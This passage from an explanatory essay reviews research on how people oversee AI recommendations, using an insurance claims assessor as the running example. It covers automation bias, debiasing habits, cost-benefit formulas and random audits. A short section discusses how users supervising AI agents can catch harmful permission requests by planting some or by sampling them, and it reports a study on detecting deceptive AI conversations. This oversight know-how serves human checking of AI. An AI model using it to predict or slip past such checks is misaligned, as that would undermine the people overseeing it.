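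A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than those without AI help. Adding rationales made screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions. The version that the websites describe reports worse results for rationales. In the passages that Wright quotes, bare recommendations improve decisions but explained ones do not, and rationales "suppress productive overrides" (correct rejections of bad advice). Screeners with rationales were especially likely to reject entries that a panel of experts would have kept.

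In the early version, screeners who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds overrode them more often, particularly when they had a rationale. This seems to conflict with the later finding, but both can be true. The researchers assigned the rationales at random but not the clicking, so the people who clicked may have been sceptical already, and a rationale can help the few who check it while discouraging most people from checking. According to Okoone, overall agreement with the AI was about 75% with or without a rationale, compared with 54% among people who never saw the AI's recommendation. Seeing any recommendation seems to have mattered far more than seeing the argument for it. The researchers also used the opinion of four experts to decide which overrides were "correct", since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

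Other recent results are mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI but did not substantially change accuracy, however persuasive they were. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. In August 2026 the researchers revised their paper, replacing the title "The Persuasion Paradox" with a milder one, and reported that the differences between their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (*p* = .055).

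On this evidence, machine explanations reliably make people agree with the machine more often, and their effect on accuracy depends on whether people can check them. A reviewer can avoid borrowing the machine's reason by writing their own before opening the explanation. If the explanation contains a better reason, the reviewer should find the fact that supports it in the original file before using it.

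### Arguing against the output

If looking for reasons in favour of an answer makes people too sure of it, looking for reasons against it might correct this. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) tested this idea in *Reasons for Confidence*. People answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that they were right. The researchers studied calibration, which is how well such probabilities match results. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give an 80% chance.

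In the first experiment, people who listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing had much better calibration than usual. In the second, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only contradicting reasons improved calibration. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already look for support when they choose an answer, so asking for more changes nothing. This is direct evidence against the habit of asking reviewers only why they accept an answer. Reviewers may be worse off than these participants, because explaining someone else's answer can create new confidence, as in the experiments that Koehler reviewed.

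An assessor can become better calibrated without getting better at catching errors. If the machine is right on 90% of claims, an assessor who lowers every estimate from 95% to 90% is better calibrated but still doesn't know which claims to hold back. Stephen Hoch (1985) did find some improvement in prediction itself among business students forecasting how their job searches would go. Those who wrote reasons why an event might not happen made more accurate forecasts, but writing reasons why it might happen did not help.

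In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared this kind of exercise with simply telling people to be fair. Students with strong views on capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. Such readers normally find the study they agree with more convincing and end up surer of their view. Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this largely corrected the bias. An assessor could similarly ask, "Would this invoice have satisfied me if the machine had recommended refusal?"

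Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tried the method on anchoring. They took a used car to German mechanics and dealers and mentioned a price that was either too high or too low. The experts' valuations shifted toward the price they had heard, but much less when the researchers first asked them for arguments against it. This is one of the more useful results for a reviewer who has already seen the machine's £4,000, because the participants were professionals valuing something in front of them.

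Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people also became less one-sided after explaining any other plausible outcome, not only the opposite one. But asking for many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) had people list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Ten were hard to think of, and people who struggled to find them became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. An assessor who can't think of a tenth objection may likewise conclude that the recommendation is sound, even if the first objection was worth checking.

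### Evidence for and against each option

In these experiments, the reviewer does the extra work. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes giving some of it to the machine. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most decision software works like Bluster. Miller calls software that works like Prudence evaluative AI.

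Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possibilities to three and lets the doctor explore each, instead of naming one disease. For one type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for, and its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller thinks that judging first and then seeing a recommendation is still Bluster's method with the answer delayed, because the machine justifies only its own choice.

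Miller supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it did best. This suggests that reviewers don't have to suppress a first impression as long as they try to refute it.

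Miller argues for a design but doesn't test it. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the design will probably demand more mental effort. He recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely, which would exclude most of the assessor's queue. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested a version of the design in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong output than people who received recommendations, but their underreliance increased slightly.

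*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less favourable results from two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI they knew was usually right. Showing them arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but none of the methods gave an overall advantage. Searching online does not protect people from an AI's errors if they search for confirmation. In the second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

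An assessor whose software only gives recommendations can ask a language model for the best case against a recommendation. The reply will be fluent whether or not the recommendation is wrong, so getting one doesn't prove that it is. The assessor can use the reply to find something specific to look up.

### A revised form of the habit

The evidence favours changing what the reviewer writes when accepting an output. A single reason is too easy to supply afterwards, and asking only for support does little for judgement. The revised note has three parts:

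- **Reason:** pay £2,140, because the total matches the flooring invoice.
- **How it could be wrong:** the leak may have started before the policy did.
- **What ruled that out:** the plumber's record dates the leak to 3 March, and the policy began in January.

Before looking for the third line, the assessor should write the second and decide what finding would stop the approval. The check can then change the decision, which a rationalisation cannot do.

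The second line is often stronger evidence than the first. In the earlier example, most of the machine's errors concern whether the policy covers the damage, so a matching total raises the chance that the recommendation is right only from 90% to 91.4%. Suppose that the plumber's date falls within the policy period in 95% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not the total matches. If the total matches and the date falls within the period, the chance rises to about 98%.

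Nobody appears to have tested this note on people reviewing machine output, and the assessor can rationalise here too. An assessor who writes "the invoice might be a forgery" but has no means of checking will write "looks genuine" and move on. A trivial worry that the assessor already knows to be false is no better. The assessor should name the most likely error that a look at the file or a phone call could expose, and the same machine's past mistakes are the best guide to it. If the assessor hasn't made the check, the third line should read "not ruled out", so that later readers of the file know the claim was approved based on the machine's track record.

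## Effort, habit and tasks beyond the reviewer's ability

A first answer and a three-line note take the claims assessor a few minutes per claim, and nobody will notice if the assessor stops writing them. In most of the experiments on judging first, the researchers or their software made participants judge first. An assessor who adopts the habit alone has to remember it and keep it up when the queue is long. People in the meal experiment found such steps more complex than ordinary advice, even though they used them for only one sitting.

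### Teaching doctors to question themselves

Doctors have a similar problem when their own first diagnosis looks convincing. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry proposed teaching emergency doctors rules for interrupting their own reasoning where it is likely to go wrong. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray deliberately looks for another. Doctors have to remember to use these strategies, whereas software or a form imposes a cognitive forcing function. The strategies ranged from universal rules to specific ones for known pitfalls, and Croskerry expected training to "inoculate" doctors against diagnostic errors.

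*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this idea on 191 final-year medical students. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of them learned to counter two biases: stopping the search after one diagnosis, and settling on a common diagnosis when an uncommon one is correct. The other 46 had those 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, everyone took an exam that included six cases designed to provoke these errors.

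| | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon, correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups reported imaginary second diagnoses at least as often as they looked for real ones, so a stronger urge to search would probably not have helped them much. The trial was small and not randomized, and could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. A single seminar is also a weak treatment. Sherbino and colleagues suggested that students may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case experienced doctors might have more to gain.

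*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which people didn't have to remember to use. The researchers randomly assigned doctors and medical students to work through ten cases online with or without it. After each case, people with the checklist were prompted to consider, among other things, whether they were sure, whether the opposite conclusion could be right, and what the worst case was. They got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for people without it. They didn't take significantly longer, and the researchers wondered whether they had simply clicked through the prompts. About three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, so it can't rule out a benefit. In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist thought it made them more careful and accurate, but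 a reviewer shouldn't judge a habit by whether it feels helpful.

Other results are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, reads the research as mixed but leaning towards a benefit. Norman and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, conclude that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, also judged that attempts to change how doctors reason had largely failed, and instead tested the effect of giving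 doctors more medical knowledge. This suggests that an hour on the machine's past mistakes would be more useful to the assessor than an hour on the theory of automation bias.

### Tying the habit to a moment

An if-then plan links a situation to an action, so it specifies what to do and when, unlike the advice to "be alert to bias." Psychologists call such a plan an implementation intention. A reviewer might plan, "If I open a claim for gradual damage, then I will type my answer before I look at the recommendation." The cue has to come before the machine's output appears, or the plan starts too late.

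*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006), combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), the tests involved over 8,000 participants, and the plans helped more than having the goal alone.

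Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports that their average effect was 0.36, or 0.27 for changes in behaviour, and that one method of correcting for bias cut the overall figure to 0.15. With an effect that small, the average planner would do better than only 56% of people who didn't plan. A plan takes a minute to make, so it's still worth making, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it.

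Most people use if-then plans to start an activity such as exercising, but the assessor needs a plan that prompts thinking. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2015), in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, found that a plan to review the available information improved the decisions of groups whose members each knew something the others didn't. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, studied a situation closer to the assessor's, in which the critical information arrives only at the moment of decision. They proposed that a plan to deliberate would help people adjust their decision to that information.

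The effects of some training do last. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that one session with a computer game or an instructional video reduced several biases, including anchoring, and that much of the improvement remained at least two months later. This is a better result than the medical seminar's, and it is evidence that training can work. But the researchers measured bias with test questions, and an assessor with forty files waiting may understand anchoring and still open the recommendation first.

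### The price of a check

A reviewer can also remember the habit and decide it isn't worth the trouble. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept an answer unchecked have often weighed the effort of checking against the value of being right. They ran five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%).

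People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking was easy. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference at these two sizes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, since following it took about as much work as solving the maze. In the clearest explanation, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit.

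People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the final study, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), people could give up some pay to get the AI's help. They valued its help more on harder mazes, and valued simple explanations more than complicated ones.

Every wrong route in these mazes visibly crossed a wall, and few errors in an insurance file are so easy to see. The results still suggest that an assessor's habit will lapse first on long files, where accepting the machine's answer unchecked saves the most work. They also suggest that reducing the effort the habit takes would help more than trying harder. For instance, the assessor could keep the policy's start date on screen and record only an answer and the fact that decides it.

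### Token guesses and copied phrases

People who want to save effort may still give a first answer, but without thinking about it. Suppose that 70% of claims deserve payment, and that the machine is wrong on a tenth of these and a tenth of the rest. A tired assessor types "pay" on every file without reading it. Like the honest first answers in the earlier example, these guesses are right 70% of the time and conflict with the machine on 34 claims in 100, including seven of its ten errors.

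A tally of accuracy and disagreements therefore can't distinguish this assessor from one who reads every file. But the 34 disputed claims are just the ones the machine recommends refusing. The three claims it wrongly recommends paying are never disputed, whereas honest answers would expose some of them. The assessor also has no disputed date or total to look up, so has to review the whole claim after each disagreement. To find out whether this has happened, the assessor can look back at claims that turned out to deserve refusal and count how many of the first answers were "refuse".

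Reasons can become just as empty. If every approval in a month reads "total matches invoice", the assessor is probably pasting the phrase. The assessor can paste the line about how the output could be wrong just as easily.

An if-then plan won't prevent this, because it makes people start typing, and they can still type an empty answer. A better safeguard is to require every first answer to include one fact from the file, as in "refuse: invoice dated before the policy". The assessor can't write that without opening the invoice. This takes longer, which is a reason to do it on fewer claims.

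### When a first answer pays

To decide which claims deserve the effort, the assessor can compare judging first with accepting every recommendation, which takes almost no time and is right 90% of the time. Subtracting the machine's accuracy from the earlier formula for final accuracy leaves:

gain = *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) − (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − HR)

As before, *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the reviewer and the machine, and HR and FAR are the uptake of correct and wrong advice. The formula subtracts the errors that the reviewer introduces from those that the reviewer corrects. If all errors cost the same, the value of judging first is then:

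value per item = gain × cost of an error − cost of the reviewer's time

With HR at 0.90 and FAR at 0.30, the assessor gains 2.2 percentage points. If an error costs £5,000, judging first is worth £110 a claim before counting the assessor's time. At £40 an hour, that pays for two and three-quarter hours, far more than most claims need. If an error costs £200, judging first is worth only £4.40, which pays for less than seven minutes. In that time the assessor must read the file and, for about a third of claims, follow up a disagreement.

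With the average switching rates from the ten pooled datasets (0.34 and 0.20), the habit lowers accuracy by 12.2 points. At £5,000 an error, that costs the insurer about £610 a claim before counting the assessor's time. The loss grows as errors become more expensive, so telling a reviewer who responds this poorly to disagreement to think for themselves when a decision matters is bad advice.

At these average rates, judging first introduces about 3.2 errors for each one it corrects, so it can still save money only if an uncaught machine error costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrongly overruled recommendation. This could be true of large frauds, but it is unlikely for routine water damage.

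### Choosing which claims to judge first

An average over all claims can hide where the benefit comes from. In an earlier example, the machine was right on 95% of burst-pipe claims, which made up three quarters of the total, and on 75% of gradual-damage claims. Suppose the assessor is right on 70% of both kinds and has the better switching rates of 0.90 and 0.30.

| | Burst pipes | Gradual damage |
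|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected, per 100 claims | 2.45 | 12.25 |
| Correct recommendations overruled, per 100 claims | 2.85 | 2.25 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.4 points | +10 points |

The entire gain in accuracy comes from gradual damage. On burst pipes, the assessor slightly lowers accuracy. Judging first only on gradual damage would raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 2.2, with a quarter of the work.

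The reviewer's skill matters as much as the machine's error rate. Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate at which judging first breaks even, before counting time:

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | Break-even error rate with better switching (0.90, 0.30) | Break-even error rate with average switching (0.34, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 60% | 8.7% | 35% |

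An assessor who used to be a plumber and is right on 90% of pipe claims should judge those first, even if the machine is wrong on only 5% of them. A colleague who is right on 70% of pipe claims shouldn't judge them first. With average switching rates, that colleague shouldn't judge first even on gradual damage claims, where the machine is wrong 25% of the time.

These figures assume two possible answers and independent errors. If the reviewer and the machine make some of the same errors, the break-even rates are higher. A weaker reviewer probably also has worse switching rates, which would raise the break-even rates further.

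Under this rule, reviewers judge first when the machine's error rate on that kind of item is above their break-even rate and the gain multiplied by the harm from an error exceeds the value of the time spent. Few reviewers know these numbers well, but most could identify the kinds of claim that the machine often gets wrong, that they understand, and that would do serious harm if wrong, and start with those.

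### Random checks

Using the habits selectively leaves most claims unchecked. If a software update made the machine worse at assessing burst-pipe claims, an assessor who always accepted its recommendations on them wouldn't find out.

To guard against this, the assessor could check a random sample, chosen with an if-then plan: "If the claim number ends in 7, then I will judge first, whatever kind of claim it is." This selects about one claim in ten, if the last digit is unrelated to the claim's contents. Each check needs to be thorough enough to establish the right answer, and the sample should include claims on which the assessor and the machine agree, since both may be wrong. In 60 such checks on burst pipes, the assessor would expect to find three machine errors if the error rate were still 5%, and nine if it had risen to 15%. From the same records, the assessor could work out how often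 their first answers were right and how well they responded to disagreements, both of which the rule requires.

Selection matters even more for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask permission for some of them, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the user is careless. If two requests in 100 are harmful, a user who reads everything and stops both still approves 98%, close to the 100% of a user who reads nothing. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful, for example by planting a few or by investigating a random sample afterwards. The user can predict what a step will change before reading the agent's account of it, but realistically only for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, and for a few others picked at random.

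### When the machine is far better

The break-even rates rise steeply as the reviewer falls behind the machine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on nine datasets. The questions tested expert knowledge, facts, and the ability to read long texts and detect deception. Three to five members of the public answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. They left one dataset out of the overall comparison because the AI got 98.3% of it right.

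On the remaining eight, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the majority answer from people 49.9%, and a single person 43.5%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Since the AI was wrong on 31.1%, checking it against the majority answer would have exposed roughly 29% of its errors. That share would have been about half if people and the AI had erred independently, but people tended to get the same questions wrong as the AI. One person's rough answer would presumably expose even fewer errors.

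Xu and colleagues compared people's confidence with the AI's to choose which questions people should decide. The best method reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be chance. The AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions to give people. For the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was uncertain.

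Experts would probably have done better on the specialist questions, and the gap could be wider with today's strongest models. The gap also varied by task. On one deception dataset, people scored 83% and the AI 82%, because people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A reviewer who is weaker overall can still be useful on the kinds of problems where the machine does no better.

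People can get good results with a machine without being able to judge its answers. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses an experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual exam questions, they did best when they didn't consult the chatbot. The reanalysis suggests that they answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't involve checking the chatbot's answers, and it stops improving on the chatbot's own results once the chatbot can correctly answer almost everything the person can.

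A rough answer is then worth little. Suppose the insurer's machine also reads engineering surveys and decides whether subsidence caused the cracks in a house. The machine is right on 99% of these claims and the assessor on 60%, with independent errors. They disagree on about 40 claims in 100, but the machine is wrong in only one of every 67 disagreements. Even an assessor who rejected 70% of the machine's wrong answers would need to accept about 99% of its correct ones to improve on its accuracy. Nearly every disagreement would therefore waste time or introduce an error.

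### What a weaker reviewer can still do

The assessor can't judge the cause of the cracks but can see in the photographs that they are in the north wall. Before opening the machine's report, the assessor writes only "north wall". Suppose that 20% of the machine's wrong reports put the cracks in a different wall, perhaps because it has mixed up two surveys, and that only 0.5% of its right ones do. A mismatch would then raise the chance that the report is wrong from 1% to about 29%. A disagreement about the cause would raise it only to 1.5%. The check misses four errors in five, but it takes seconds and the assessor can trust the result.

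The part of a question given to a person has to bear on the original question. Xu and colleagues had the AI divide the questions it was least certain about into smaller ones and gave people the parts it was unsure about. In small samples, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on searches for facts, but fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science. Dividing the question made no difference on deception, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation. For example, people answered questions about gardening advice when the real question was whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

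A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can also test whether the machine is consistent. The assessor could submit the same survey several times in fresh sessions, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name. If the machine gives subsidence as the cause in one session and a leaking drain in another, at least one answer is incomplete or wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a machine can repeat the same mistake every time. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question, and on the deception tasks neither agreement among them nor the AI's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

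If none of these checks is possible, the assessor can honestly write only "accepted on the machine's record, cause not checked". That record should come from claims of the same kind and from the current version of the machine, since an update can make old results irrelevant. The note doesn't make the decision more accurate, but it lets a manager count the unchecked claims and send a random few to an engineer. If nearly every subsidence claim has this note, the company is paying the assessor to forward the machine's reports and should probably spend more of that money on the engineer.
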